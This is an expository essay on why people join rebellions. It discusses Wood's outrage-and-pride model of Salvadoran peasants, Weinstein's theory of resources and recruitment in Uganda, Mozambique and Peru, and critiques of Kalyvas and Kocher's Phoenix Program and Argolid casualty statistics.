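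Wood thinks that poor prospects of victory did not discourage people who acted from outrage, because the value of defiance lies in the act itself. A woman who carries food to a guerrilla camp at night has defied the army even if soldiers destroy the camp the next day.

The remaining reason is pride in agency, the satisfaction that long-subordinated people take in successfully asserting their interests. Landlords had justified their power by claiming that peasants were incapable of running anything. "We are capable of managing these properties," a cooperative leader told Wood. When she asked another man what had changed, he put his hands together, bowed his head and avoided her eyes, as he would once have done before a landlord. Then he threw back his shoulders and beat the air with his fist. A member of a land defence committee was unsure whether wages would rise, but counted it a victory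 that people no longer saw peasants as slaves.

Activists also insisted that the changes were their own work. One said that they had already seen the new dawn and that "we created it". Wood argues that most theories of collective action have trouble explaining this wish for authorship, since someone who only wanted land should not care much who had won it.

Unlike defiance, pride in agency depends on success. Peasants whom soldiers drive off an estate on the first morning have still defied the landlord, but they have less to be proud of. Wood means the pleasure of doing what others have always said one could not do, which she distinguishes from the thrills and looting that the political scientist Edward Banfield had in mind when he claimed that Americans rioted in the 1960s "mainly for fun and profit".

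### From outrage to pride

The balance between these reasons shifted during the war. In the 1970s, when protest was mostly open and unarmed, religious activists helped bring tens of thousands of people to national marches. The killings then forced people to choose between fleeing, staying neutral and helping one side. Those who helped the rebels at this stage usually did so alone and in secret, and Wood thinks they acted mainly from outrage.

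Many theories of social movements predict that people will protest more when the political system opens up and protest becomes more likely to succeed. In El Salvador, however, some people became more deeply involved as the system closed. Outrage can explain this, because the killings that made taking part more dangerous also gave people more reason to defy the government.

During the stalemate, supporters could act together and openly. They founded cooperatives, occupied estates and defended them against the owners. As they succeeded, their pride grew, and others joined them. Some supporters came to act out of pride as well as outrage, or out of pride instead, while newcomers could be motivated mainly by pride from the start.

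This sequence fits the history of the war, but the falling danger explains part of it more simply, since more people will take part when the risk is lower even if their motives stay the same. The rising numbers therefore cannot show that pride had become more important. Wood bases that claim on what people told her and on how they behaved when they drew the maps.

She also says she cannot tell whether people expected from the start to enjoy asserting themselves or discovered the pleasure only after they began. If they discovered it later, pride explains why they continued but not why they started.

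### A model of outrage and pride

Wood (2003) states the argument mathematically in *A Model of High-Risk Collective Action by Subordinate Social Actors*. She starts from economist Thomas Schelling's threshold model, in which what a person gains or loses by taking part depends on how many others do. In most models of this kind, people care only about their own gain from the result. In Wood's, some people also value defiance, whatever others do, and some value pride in agency, which they feel only if they take part and the action succeeds.

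The following numbers are invented to illustrate how this works. Let n be the percentage of people taking part. Suppose that a typical peasant values defiance at 2 and expects pride worth 0.05n, since a larger group is more likely to succeed. The expected cost is 6 − 0.05n, since the danger to each person falls as more take part. The peasant joins if the benefit is at least as large as the cost:

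2 + 0.05n ≥ 6 − 0.05n

This is true when n is 40 or more.

| Percentage taking part (n) | Benefit of joining | Cost of joining | Typical peasant joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | No |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | No |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | Yes (just) |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

Someone whose outrage makes defiance worth 7 joins even if nobody else does, because 7 is more than 6. For this person, joining is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do. The typical peasant is instead in an assurance game, in which joining is the best choice only if enough others join. One village could therefore rebel while another with the same grievances stays quiet, because villagers expect their neighbors to rebel in the first and not in the second.

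The example can also represent the change from terror to stalemate. Suppose 15 percent of the people value defiance at 7. During the terror they act alone, because the others will not join until n reaches 40. If the army becomes more restrained and the cost falls by 3 at every level of participation, the others will join once n reaches 10, so the defiant 15 percent are enough to bring them in.

Suppose next that participation climbs to 60 percent and the army goes back to behaving as it did before. The benefit is now 5 and the cost is 3, so people keep participating. One of Wood's aims was to explain how activism could persist like this after the extraordinary circumstances in which it began, first terror and then stalemate, had passed. Schelling's model does not explain how a group moves from general inaction to general participation. To explain that step, Wood uses work by David Lewis and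 Peyton Young on conventions, patterns of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow them.

Wood points out that Olson had already allowed for people who find it worthwhile to provide a public good alone. Olson's usual example would be someone with such a large stake in the result that they profit even after paying for all of it. Wood's defiant peasants don't need such a stake because they find the act itself rewarding.

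They also help explain who acts before a group is strong enough to protect anyone, a question the security account leaves open. But they did not found the FMLN. With two exceptions, the top leaders of its five factions were university students or professionals who had turned to revolutionary politics in the early 1970s. Wood's model is about the peasants who helped an organisation that these students and professionals had already started.

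The model shows that her explanation is consistent and that a few outraged people can set off a much larger movement, but not that this is what happened. Nobody measured how much Salvadoran peasants valued defiance or pride, and the model could reproduce almost any pattern if those values were chosen freely. It does imply that after a visible defeat, people who take part out of pride should drop out, while people who act from defiance should continue as long as they can bear the consequences. Researchers could look for this difference.

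### Whom pride moves

Wood does not expect pride in agency to matter in every movement. Middle-class environmental campaigners, for example, may be morally outraged and may enjoy marching and singing together, but they take having some influence over their lives for granted. She expects pride in agency to be a powerful motive for people who have long been subordinate and are now rejecting that position.

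Wood finds similar motives in studies of other movements. The historian Ranajit Guha argued that self-respect mattered more than economic gain in peasant risings in colonial India, and that peasants might even rebel against their economic interests. Studies of trade unionists in Guatemala in the 1980s and South Africa in the 1970s also emphasise dignity and citizenship. In Dennis Chong's account of the American civil rights movement, as in Wood's of El Salvador, committed people begin, their early victories show that success is possible, and others follow. But Chong explains this more by social pressure and people's concern for their reputations. This pattern of growth is therefore not enough to show that pride drove a movement.

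Subordination alone also did not produce pride in agency; peasants needed some prospect of success. Salvadoran peasants remained subordinate for decades after the uprising of 1932 but mostly stayed quiet, and many who lived through the civil war never took part. In Usulután, the prospect of success depended partly on the guerrillas, who had helped to drive the landlords away. Unarmed farmers' pride in running an estate therefore rested on a military stalemate.

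Some of the peasants' gains lasted. The FMLN became a legal political party and won the municipal elections in Jiquilisco, the district around the Hacienda California, in 1997 and 2000. Anderson (2004), reviewing Wood's book in the magazine *America*, notes that the old domination by landlords and soldiers had largely ended, although the peasants were still poor and had received much less land than they had hoped.

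Wood's findings apply most directly to civilians who helped the rebels while living at home, so they are compatible with Viterna's finding that a significant number of women in the guerrilla army had joined mainly to survive. A woman may join the guerrillas because government soldiers have destroyed her village and she has nowhere else to live, while a farmer who still has a house and a field can choose each week whether to send the guerrillas food.

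## Joining for pay or for a cause: resources and ideology in rebel recruitment

The guerrillas in El Salvador could pay their supporters very little, while rebels elsewhere have had drug money or a foreign government's backing and could reward recruits at once. Weinstein (2005), in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, argues that this difference shapes who joins a group and how the group then behaves. He looks at recruitment from the perspective of leaders, who need people willing to obey orders and keep fighting after a defeat but cannot tell which volunteers will.

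### Greed and grievance

The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler had already argued that money does more than injustice to start civil wars. *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (Collier and Hoeffler 2000) begins with the collective action problem, which discourages people from fighting to end a shared injustice but not from fighting for loot, because loot goes only to those who take it. Kalyvas and Kocher quote Collier's view that for rebels who seek justice the problem "would usually be insuperable".

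Collier and Hoeffler tested the idea with statistics on 161 countries since 1960. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, the political scientist James Fearon re-examined their work and quoted their best-known finding, that exports of primary commodities, such as oil and crops, were "the strongest single influence" on a country's risk of conflict. In a later version of the study, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) found that inequality, a lack of political rights, and ethnic and religious divisions explained little about where wars broke out, while economic conditions explained considerably more.

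These results describe countries, so they give little evidence of why any particular person joined. Even rebels with a sincere cause need rifles and food, so wars may be more common wherever rebels can raise money, whatever their motives. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that their economic variables could also reflect some grievances. Poverty, for example, makes fighters cheap to hire and may also make them angry. Fearon suggests that oil exporters are prone to war partly because their governments are weaker than those of other countries with similar incomes, and he finds support for this in data on how well governments honour contracts.

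The theoretical premise is also open to doubt. If staying home is as dangerous as fighting, as Kalyvas and Kocher think it often is, then people who want justice add little to their risk by fighting for it.

Collier's argument gradually became less about greed. Collier (2000), in *Economic Causes of Civil Conflict and Their Implications for Policy*, already held that civil wars occur where rebel organisations are financially viable. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) considered the feasibility of rebellion alongside its motivation. A theory of feasibility can predict where wars will happen without explaining what the fighters want. Weinstein takes up that question, accepting that money makes rebellion easier and asking whom it attracts.

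### What a rebel leader cannot see

In *Inside Rebellion*, Weinstein (2006) divides potential recruits into investors and consumers. Investors are dedicated to the organisation's cause and will make sacrifices now in return for rewards later, while consumers want short-term gains. Recruits know which type they are, but the leader does not. Asking them helps little, because those who want to loot can also claim to be devoted.

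What rebel leaders can offer recruits depends on the resources they start with. Economic endowments are sources of money, such as minerals, taxes, crime or a foreign patron. Social endowments are the beliefs, expectations and norms that people in an ethnic, religious or ideological group share. Leaders with money can pay recruits immediately, while those without it have to make promises, which people believe only if they have some tie to the leaders.

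A promise can sort recruits when pay cannot, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that, for one man, the danger and lost work of joining are equivalent to losing 40 days' wages. A rich group pays him 50 days' wages immediately. A poor group promises him a farm worth 400 days' wages after victory in four years, and will give farms only to those who fought. He thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the rebels will win and keep their word, so the promise has an expected value of 100 days' wages, four years from now.

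Suppose an investor values a reward one year away at 90 percent of the same reward today, and a consumer values it at 50 percent. A reward of 100 promised in four years is then worth about 66 today to the investor (100 × 0.9⁴) and about 6 to the consumer (100 × 0.5⁴).

| Recruit | Offered 50 now | Promised 400 after victory |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Gains 10 and joins | Gains 26 and joins |
| Consumer | Gains 10 and joins | Loses 34 and stays home |

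Both the consumer and the investor accept pay, so the leader can't tell them apart by their acceptance. Only the investor accepts the promise. If 100 of the 1,000 young men in a district are investors and the rest are consumers, the rich group can enlist all 1,000, but 900 of them will be consumers. The poor group can enlist only the 100 investors.

Trust also matters in this example. If the leaders are strangers and the investor puts the chance of getting his farm at one in ten, the promise is worth only 26 to him, and nobody joins. Shared religion or ethnicity can help a poor group by making its promises believable, even if it doesn't make recruits more patient.

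If a rival group arrives and pays 70, even the investor prefers the 70 to a promise worth 66, and the poor group loses its recruits. Weinstein similarly concludes in his book that where starting a rebellion is easy, groups that rely on money crowd out those that rely on social ties.

An investor can act without conviction. The man in the example wants a farm and is willing to wait for it. Weinstein's article describes activists who hope to reap large personal gains after victory, while his book describes investors as dedicated to the cause. These motives are different but often go together, since someone who believes in a movement is more likely to trust its promises. A recruit who would fight even if he expected no farm is acting from conviction. If he would leave as soon as he stopped expecting one, he is acting for material reward, as the looter is, but is willing to wait longer for it.

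### Activist and opportunistic rebellions

Weinstein calls a movement of investors an activist rebellion and a movement of consumers an opportunistic one. He argues that this difference in membership affects almost everything the group does.

Leaders of an opportunistic rebellion cannot easily forbid looting, because many of their fighters came for the loot and would leave without it. Villagers learn to expect abuse and hide their food or resist. The fighters retaliate, which leads to more resistance and more retaliation. They often punish the wrong people because they have few local ties and little good information. In an activist rebellion, commanders can let small units act on their own because the members share norms. They can also bargain with villagers for food, and the villagers have some reason to expect them to keep the bargain.

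Weinstein therefore expects the worst violence from rebels who are materially strong. Several other theories attribute attacks on civilians to weakness, for example when losing groups attack to show they are still determined.

He also thinks that groups mostly change in one direction. A shock that brings in new members or breaks up old networks can turn an activist group opportunistic. An opportunistic group finds it much harder to reform, since it would have to replace its members and win over villagers who remember how it used to behave.

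In the model in *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, rebels who fight for material gains must share them, but psychological rewards, such as taking part in making history, do not shrink when more people enjoy them. Fighters who want a share of a diamond field therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out, unlike those who want to defy a hated government.

### Uganda, Mozambique and Peru

Weinstein interviewed nearly two hundred combatants and civilians in three countries and compared four rebel organisations.

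| Organisation | Main endowment | Type | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army (NRA), Uganda, 1981–1986 | Ethnic ties | Activist | Selective; responsible for comparatively little of the killing |
| Shining Path, Peru, national organisation, 1980–1992 | Ideology | Activist | Selective; no statistically significant difference between rebel and state killings |
| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga Valley committee, from 1980 | Drug trade | Opportunistic | Selective at first, later indiscriminate; rebels killed more than the state |
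| RENAMO, Mozambique, 1976–1992 | Foreign patron | Opportunistic | Indiscriminate and brutal; rebels did the vast majority of the killing |

A Ugandan villager whom Weinstein calls Samuel first met the NRA at two in the morning, when he and his father were rounding up escaped cattle. A local leader among the rebels asked the father for his support and warned that they would kill him and his children if he reported them. The two men began to supply food. Meanwhile, government soldiers, most of them from another ethnic group, were killing people and raping women in the village. Samuel came to see the rebels as different and joined one of the elected councils through which they governed. Villagers could report fighters' misconduct to the councils, and commanders punished it.

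A seventeen-year-old whom Weinstein calls Luis saw RENAMO arrive in the Mozambican village of Marínguè in September 1979. The rebels cut off a local leader's ear, killed seven people they accused of having relatives on the government's side, and took away young boys. Luis's family gave the rebels some food, but they decided it was too little and took all the food in the house. At a public meeting, a commander said the group was fighting the government and its system. Many people in central Mozambique disliked that government, which they thought favoured southerners, but the theft and rape made the message hard to believe.

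After a second attack in 1982, Luis's family moved to an area under rebel influence because government troops had failed to protect their village, which had become too obvious a target. The family gave RENAMO food every week because the rebels severely punished anyone who refused. Luis understood what the rebels were fighting for but never made sense of their brutality. His family clearly collaborated for safety. Samuel's motives were more mixed, since he began under a death threat and later became a willing supporter.

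Peru offers the most informative comparison, because both organisations belonged to the Shining Path, a Communist movement, and professed the same ideology. The national leadership punished errors severely, while the regional committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley, where the drug trade supported the rebels, became known for indiscipline and for mistreating civilians. This is good evidence that money matters even where official doctrine stays the same.

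It is weaker evidence for how money matters. Weinstein argues that pay attracts people who were less committed to begin with. But violence in the valley was selective at first, so drug money may also have changed fighters who had joined from conviction. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need data on individual recruits, such as those from a later survey of former fighters in Sierra Leone.

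RENAMO fits the theory less well than the table suggests. The boys from Marínguè had no choice about joining, so they were neither investors nor consumers. The peasants who joined RENAMO to destroy the government's new villages seem to have acted largely from grievance. A group can therefore behave as the theory expects of an opportunistic rebellion even if most of its recruits were not opportunists.

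### Loyalty after joining

The rebel leaders in Weinstein's account worry about what kind of person a recruit is. Gates (2002), in the earlier paper *Recruitment and Allegiance*, concentrates on what a recruit does after joining. He uses principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how to get work out of people who cannot be fully supervised. His model requires that a recruit do at least as well by joining as by staying out and, after joining, at least as well by fighting as by shirking or defecting.

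A simplified version of the second condition shows why pay may not be enough. Let w be a fighter's pay, e the cost to him of fighting hard, and b the satisfaction he takes in being loyal to his comrades or his cause. If he shirks, he still collects w, but with probability p his commander catches him and imposes a penalty F. He fights if

w + b − e ≥ w − pF

Pay appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, which leaves b + pF ≥ e. Wages can persuade a man to join, but they will not make him fight unless his commander can see what he does and withhold the money. Otherwise the commander has to rely on loyalty or fear.

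Gates finds that geography, ethnicity and ideology all shape recruitment, deter defection and help determine military success. In the terms used here, distance lowers p, because a commander sees less of what happens in remote units. Shared ethnicity or belief can raise b. In the model, ideology is therefore useful even to a leader who cares only about winning.

Gates's model also implies that the same man may loot in one group and behave well in another. Weinstein, by contrast, traces indiscipline mainly to the people a group lets in. If supervision and loyalty matter as much as they do in Gates's model, a rich group could prevent some of this indiscipline by tying pay to conduct, though this is easier in a camp than among small bands scattered over a mountain range.

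### Ideology as a tool and as a commitment

In the economic account, rebel leaders use ideology because it reduces the need for wages and supervision. Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood (2014) argue in *Ideology in civil war* that this account leaves out half of ideology's role. They define ideology as a set of ideas that identifies a group of people, such as a class or an ethnic group, describes its grievances, sets goals on its behalf and proposes a programme of action, however vague.

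They accept that ideology is a useful tool, even for a leader who doesn't believe in it. Recruits arrive with different motives but can learn to act together through a shared doctrine. A unit that has lost contact with its commander can use the doctrine to work out what the commander would want.

Leaders can also use ideology to deceive. In Weinstein's theory, the recruit hides how committed he is from the leader. Thaler, in *Strategic Pandering and Rebel Recruitment*, models the opposite case, in which leaders hide their real aims. They claim to sympathize with people's grievances, often symbolic or emotional ones, and so win support from people who would oppose them if they knew more. If this is common, a promise may attract sincere believers to a movement with insincere leaders, and the recruits' conviction would be a poor guide to what the group will do in power.

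Members who are committed to an ideology act on it because they think it is right. They may refuse a tactic that would help them win, or persist in one that harms them. Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood argue that theories focused on structure and incentives cannot explain some of the most important differences between armed groups, including why some carry out mass killings.

Ideology's roles as a commitment and as a tool are hard to separate in practice. The NRA's restraint towards villagers might have come from its principles, but it also brought the rebels food and recruits. A better test of commitment would be whether a group kept a rule that did it serious harm. Even as a tool, ideology depends partly on commitment, because a doctrine can hold a unit together only if some members believe it, or at least if most think the others do.

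Weinstein anticipated this criticism. He does not deny that ideology and leadership affect how groups recruit and fight, but he argues that both are outcomes a good theory should explain. He thinks the resources available at the start explain much of why groups with strong ideologies form in some places and not in others. If pay is unavailable, only leaders who can draw on shared beliefs or loyalties will get a rebellion going.

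This is a reasonable account of where ideological groups come from, but it does not make their beliefs unimportant. Weinstein classes both the NRA and the Shining Path as activist, and both kept their fighters under control. Yet the NRA won a reputation for restraint, while the Shining Path's leaders adopted violence as a way of cleansing the countryside. Discipline explains why fighters in both groups carried out their leaders' policies, but not why those policies were so different. The leaders' beliefs are an obvious possible explanation.

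### Kalyvas and Kocher's objections

Kalyvas and Kocher criticise Weinstein in a footnote to their article on free riding. They first object to the idea that only well-funded groups attract people with club goods, since even a poor group can offer protection. Barbara Walter, who studies extremist groups in civil wars, also lists security, along with money and plunder, among the private rewards that rebels normally offer.

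Weinstein can accept much of this. If all groups offer protection, protection cannot explain why some groups loot and others do not, and his theory needs only a difference in how much they pay. But the objection weakens his account of how poor groups get committed members. In the example above, the consumer stayed home because the promise was worth 6 to him and joining cost 40. If joining also brings him safety worth 40, he gains 6 and joins. Once staying home is dangerous enough, a poor group will attract consumers as well, and its leader must again guess which recruits are committed.

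Such a group needs another way to choose its members. In Samuel's account, the councils that supplied the NRA with recruits used their local knowledge to weed out thieves and lazy people. Neighbours who have known a recruit since childhood can judge his character in a way that a commander from outside cannot. This fits Kalyvas and Kocher's prediction that rebels will turn away people who want protection without contributing. It also fits Weinstein's emphasis on social ties, though here the ties help by giving leaders information rather than by making their promises believable.

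Kalyvas and Kocher also question the assumption that people who join for personal gain will remain motivated by it, since a group might train them into motivated and disciplined fighters. In a small example from Weinstein's own evidence, NRA fighters took government informers into the forest for political instruction, accepted those who admitted what they had done and agreed to support the rebellion, and killed the rest. Informers could have pretended to convert to save their lives, so the practice shows only that the rebels thought conversion possible.

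Weinstein would answer that rich groups rarely manage this, because training takes time and discipline, and consumers can leave for better pay or demand the right to loot. But other research suggests that a group's ties matter more than its wealth. Blattman, in *Paul Staniland studies armed groups in Kashmir in a new paper*, quotes Staniland's conclusion that groups with strong prewar ties can absorb large amounts of money without losing discipline, whereas money causes infighting in groups with weak ties. On this view, Weinstein's warning applies only to groups with weak ties. It would also help explain how a movement could grow rich during a war and still behave like an activist rebellion.

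Leaders also need recruits who can fight. Albrecht (2022) finds that successful groups in the Syrian civil war benefited from combat-ready men at the start and highly committed recruits later. This order should have been risky if Weinstein is right that early recruits permanently set a group's character. In *Veterans, Novices, and Patterns of Rebel Recruitment*, Perkoski and Worsnop (2025) likewise argue that groups need experienced fighters most at particular moments, such as when they are building or rebuilding their organisation or competing with rivals. They add that veterans bring serious drawbacks as well as skills. A leader may therefore knowingly accept a less committed recruit who already knows how to fight.

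The last objection is that an army of undisciplined opportunists can survive only if the state is extremely weak or absent. Weinstein had tried to account for state strength by choosing Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, where, he writes, the government was too weak to stop rebels from building a rural base but its army was strong enough to threaten them. RENAMO fought such a government for sixteen years. In Marínguè, government troops drove the rebels into the bush after three months in 1979 but failed to repel them in 1982. But RENAMO had South African support, and a foreign patron may keep alive a group that would otherwise collapse. Kalyvas and Kocher do not say how weak a state has to be, so it is difficult to tell whether Mozambique fits their rule.

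## Was it more dangerous to join or to stay out?

The security account depends on Kalyvas and Kocher's claim that in many insurgencies, people who stayed out were in about as much danger as people who joined, and sometimes in more. Tullock, Collier and Wood all took joining to be more dangerous. To settle the question for a particular war, a researcher needs to know how many people in one place joined, how many stayed out, and how many in each group died. Armed groups hide their membership, so these numbers are hard to get.

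Counts of the dead are easier to find, but they can mislead. According to Fandom's wiki article *Colombian conflict*, Colombia's National Centre for Historical Memory found that the war there killed 177,307 civilians and 40,787 fighters between 1958 and 2013. More than four civilians died for every fighter, but civilians outnumbered fighters by far more than four to one, so the average fighter was much more likely to die than the average civilian. This still doesn't settle whether joining was more dangerous than staying out, because the security account is mainly about people in contested villages, above all young men, and the average civilian may have lived in a city far from the fighting.

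Kalyvas and Kocher looked for better figures in the files of the Phoenix Program in Vietnam and in records from the Argolid in Greece. The Vietnamese figures are more dramatic, but they are based on an error in the database.

### The Phoenix files

In 1968 the American and South Vietnamese governments began the Phoenix Program to pool what their many police and military forces knew about the Vietcong. It targeted clandestine officials and organisers rather than full-time soldiers. It left behind a database of 73,697 suspected agents. By the end, government forces had killed 15,438 of them, or about 21 percent.

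Kalyvas and Kocher see Phoenix as a hard test of their own argument. A wealthy and sophisticated bureaucracy made its best attempt to tell agents from innocent people, so if it failed, poorer governments would probably do worse.

From January 1971, officials marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified him as an agent. All other suspects were "unconfirmed". Kalyvas and Kocher compared what happened to the two groups from that month on.

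| Fate | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.4% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

On these figures, the suspects with the least evidence against them were more than four times as likely to die as confirmed suspects, and nearly 24 times as likely to be captured. Kalyvas and Kocher thought most confirmed suspects were real agents, while the unconfirmed group included many innocent people, who are easier to catch. The defections seemed to fit this explanation too, since committed agents would be less willing to change sides.

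### Estimating how many victims were innocent

The database does not record who was really innocent, so Kalyvas and Kocher estimated the number from three assumptions. They assumed that everyone on the list was either an agent or an innocent person, with nobody in between. They also assumed that confirmation made no difference in itself. All agents ran one risk of death or capture, p, and all innocent people ran another, q. If the confirmed group contained V₁ agents and I₁ innocent people, and the unconfirmed group V₂ and I₂, then

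pV₁ + qI₁ = 475

pV₂ + qI₂ = 26,733

where 475 and 26,733 are the numbers of confirmed and unconfirmed suspects whom government forces killed or captured.

Kalyvas and Kocher's remaining assumption was that the ratio of innocent people to agents was about 26 times as high among unconfirmed suspects as among confirmed ones. They based this on the ratio of people killed or captured to people still at large, which was about 1.6 among unconfirmed suspects and about 0.06 among confirmed ones, or roughly 26 times as high.

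These conditions do not give a single answer, but they limit the possibilities.

| | Fewest innocent victims | Intermediate solution | Most innocent victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people killed or captured | 26,519 | 26,864 | 27,207 |
| Agents killed or captured | 689 | 344 | 1 |
| Share of listed innocent people killed or captured | 99.9% | 86% | 76% |
| Share of listed agents killed or captured | 2.1% | 1.2% | Almost 0% |

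They estimate from this that Phoenix killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. For deaths alone, their lowest estimate was 8,811 innocent people and 1,896 agents, a ratio they give as 4.7 to 1.

The minimum number of innocent victims per agent depends heavily on the assumption about the ratio of 26. If the two groups differed exactly as much in membership as in their fates, then being innocent must have largely decided who was caught. Without this assumption, the minimum is much lower. If every confirmed suspect was an agent, an agent's risk of death or capture was 475 in 8,079, or 5.9 percent, and there could have been as few as 13 innocent victims for each agent.

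The two sets of estimates also conflict. By the lowest estimate for deaths alone, government forces killed 1,896 agents, but the other estimate puts the total killed and captured at no more than 689. The ratios of 4.7 to 1 and 38 to 1 therefore cannot both be right, and the first is not just a more cautious version of the second. Even so, 13 to 1 would be a terrible record, and Kalyvas and Kocher's broader conclusion would still hold if the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed suspects were real.

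### The error in the database

Kalyvas and Kocher considered whether suspects were confirmed because they had survived. Officials needed time to gather three sources on a suspect, and might have stopped looking once he was dead. Kalyvas and Kocher could not rule this out, but doubted it for two reasons. Officials kept collecting information about prisoners, so prisoners should have been confirmed more often than the dead, but they were confirmed less often. The fates of confirmed and unconfirmed suspects should also have become more alike over time, but a wide gap remained.

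Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found the real explanation by studying which entries in the same database were blank. The database mixes two kinds of record. Officials opened biographical records for 25,638 suspects who were still at large. They used a different form for the other 48,074 people, who entered the database only after they had died, been captured or defected, which the programme called neutralisation.

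Only the biographical form recorded whether a suspect was confirmed. The original computer system stored the answer as a 1 or a 0, and a later conversion to a modern format turned every 0 into a "No", even on records where the question did not apply. All 48,074 neutralisation records therefore appeared to describe unconfirmed suspects. The unconfirmed group seemed to suffer very heavy losses because it contained nearly everyone whose record began with death, capture or defection.

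To Van Xiem's case shows how misleading this could be. He had been a full member of the Communist party since 1951, and in 1966 he came from North Vietnam to work with the party's farmers' association in the South. The security forces did not know about him until he defected in March 1971, and officials entered him in the database four days later. Because he had a neutralisation record, this experienced party official counted as an unconfirmed suspect.

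Combining the two studies' figures gives a rough comparison without the error. All the confirmed suspects must have had biographical records, which leaves about 17,600 unconfirmed suspects with such records. About 16,400 of them were still at large at the end, so about 7 percent had died, been captured or defected, compared with 6 percent of confirmed suspects. The large difference that Kalyvas and Kocher set out to explain almost disappears, although the studies cover slightly different periods and Douglass suspects that some of the later changes to biographical records were mistakes.

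Their reasons for doubting that survival explained the difference also fail. Officials did update prisoners' files, but neutralisation records had no usable entry for confirmation, whatever an interrogator learned. The two groups' fates also could not become more alike while every new neutralisation record counted as unconfirmed.

The error affects another debate about Phoenix. Thomas Thayer, a Defense Department analyst during the war, believed that the programme caught low-ranking agents and missed important ones. Kalyvas and Kocher replied that their results changed little when they accounted for party membership and seniority. We would expect this result from an error that affected suspects of every rank, so the finding gives no reason to reject Thayer's view.

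Without a valid comparison between confirmed and unconfirmed suspects, neither 38 to 1 nor 4.7 to 1 has any support. Phoenix still had plenty of room for mistakes, because only about a third of the killings and captures came from operations against a specific person. A South Vietnamese colonel recalled that men in one of the special units would accuse a woman of working for the Vietcong if she turned them down. An American adviser remembered an informer who denounced the people his family owed money to. Such stories show that some victims were innocent, but they don't show how many.

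Douglass concludes that the government found many suspects with verifiable links to the Vietcong. He thinks the Phoenix programme posed a credible risk to rebels who might otherwise have worked openly and to civilians undecided about joining. If he is right, the programme made joining more dangerous, which is the effect targeted violence should have under the security account.

### From the list to the village

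Even accurate figures for the people on the Phoenix list would not show whether joining was safer than staying out, because a villager's danger also depends on his chance of being listed.

Suppose Kalyvas and Kocher's intermediate estimate is correct, and government forces killed or captured 86 percent of listed innocent villagers and 1.2 percent of listed agents. Suppose also that 60 percent of all agents were listed. An agent's overall risk would be 60 percent of 1.2 percent, or 0.7 percent. If 2 percent of innocent villagers were listed, their risk would be 1.7 percent, and staying out would be more dangerous than joining. If only 0.5 percent were listed, their risk would be 0.4 percent, and staying out would be safer. The two risks are equal when about 0.8 percent of innocent villagers are listed.

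The intermediate estimate implies that the list included about 31,300 innocent people, or only about 0.2 percent of South Vietnam's roughly 17 million inhabitants. So even on Kalyvas and Kocher's own figures, the average person was safer from Phoenix by staying out, unless far fewer than 60 percent of agents were on the list.

The danger varied widely from person to person, however. More than three-quarters of the people on the list were men, and more than 70 percent were of military age. Douglass found that government forces had killed 25 percent of the listed men but only 6 percent of the women, who were much more likely to be captured. A young man in a contested district may have been in far more danger than the national average suggests, but nobody knows what share of the innocent young men in such districts were on the list.

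The same reasoning applies to another of Kalyvas and Kocher's examples. In 2004 the Red Cross reported that some military intelligence officers in Iraq thought 70 to 90 percent of the people in custody there had been arrested by mistake. Suppose that 100 insurgents live in a town of 10,000 people, and that soldiers arrest 100 residents, 80 of them by mistake. One in five insurgents is in prison, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the other residents, so it is much safer not to be an insurgent even though most of the prisoners are innocent.

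Kalyvas and Kocher recognise that their Vietnamese data cannot show who was safer overall. Phoenix accounted for only a small part of the violence in Vietnam, where bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also do not know how many people belonged to the Vietcong. They meant their figures mainly to show that innocent suspects are easier to catch than real agents. The Greek and Salvadoran stories still support that idea, but the statistics from Vietnam no longer do.

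### Fighters and civilians in the Argolid

The Greek figures are more useful because they cover a whole rural population, including fighters. From September 1943 to September 1944, the Communist-led resistance army ELAS fought German troops and local militias that worked with them. Using archives and more than 150 interviews, Kalyvas and Kocher counted 353 civilians killed by the Germans and the militias and 372 killed by the rebels. About 90 percent of the dead were men of military age (18 to 45).

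Kalyvas and Kocher estimated that 30 percent of the rural population of 45,140 were men of military age. They compared the share of these men who died as civilians with the share of local fighters who died in action.

| Group | Estimated number | Deaths | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men of military age, killed as civilians | 13,542 | 653 | 4.82% |
| Local rebels | 500 | 20 | 4.00% |
| Local militiamen | 300 | 14 | 4.67% |
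| All local fighters | 800 | 34 | 4.25% |

The article gives the wrong number of military-age men killed by the rebels. It reports 353 deaths, or 2.47 percent of such men, but 353 is 2.61 percent of 13,542. The table above uses 335, which matches the published percentage and is also 90 percent of the 372 people the rebels killed. Using 353 would raise the total for civilian men from 4.82 to 4.95 percent, which makes little difference to the argument.

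A more misleading figure comes from expressing both kinds of death as a share of all military-age men, which Kalyvas and Kocher say makes the contrast starker. This gives 4.82 percent for civilians and only 0.25 percent for fighters, but the second figure is 34 deaths divided by 13,542 men, most of whom never fought and so could not have died as fighters. If ten men from a village of 1,000 went to war and all died, the same calculation would give 1 percent. The proper comparison is between 4.82 percent for civilians and 4.25 percent for fighters.

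That gap is small and is based on only 34 deaths among fighters. Five more deaths among them would have made fighting the more dangerous choice. Allowing for chance in how many fighters died that year, their true risk of death might have been anywhere from about 3 to 6 percent.

The number of local rebels is also doubtful. Kalyvas and Kocher based their figure of 500 on the approximate strength of the ELAS regiment in the area before the Germans left. But the regiment also recruited from neighbouring Korinthia, while the 20 deaths include only fighters from the Argolid. If only half the regiment came from the Argolid, 20 of 250 local rebels died, or 8 percent. Local rebels were safer than civilian men only if they made up at least 415 of the 500.

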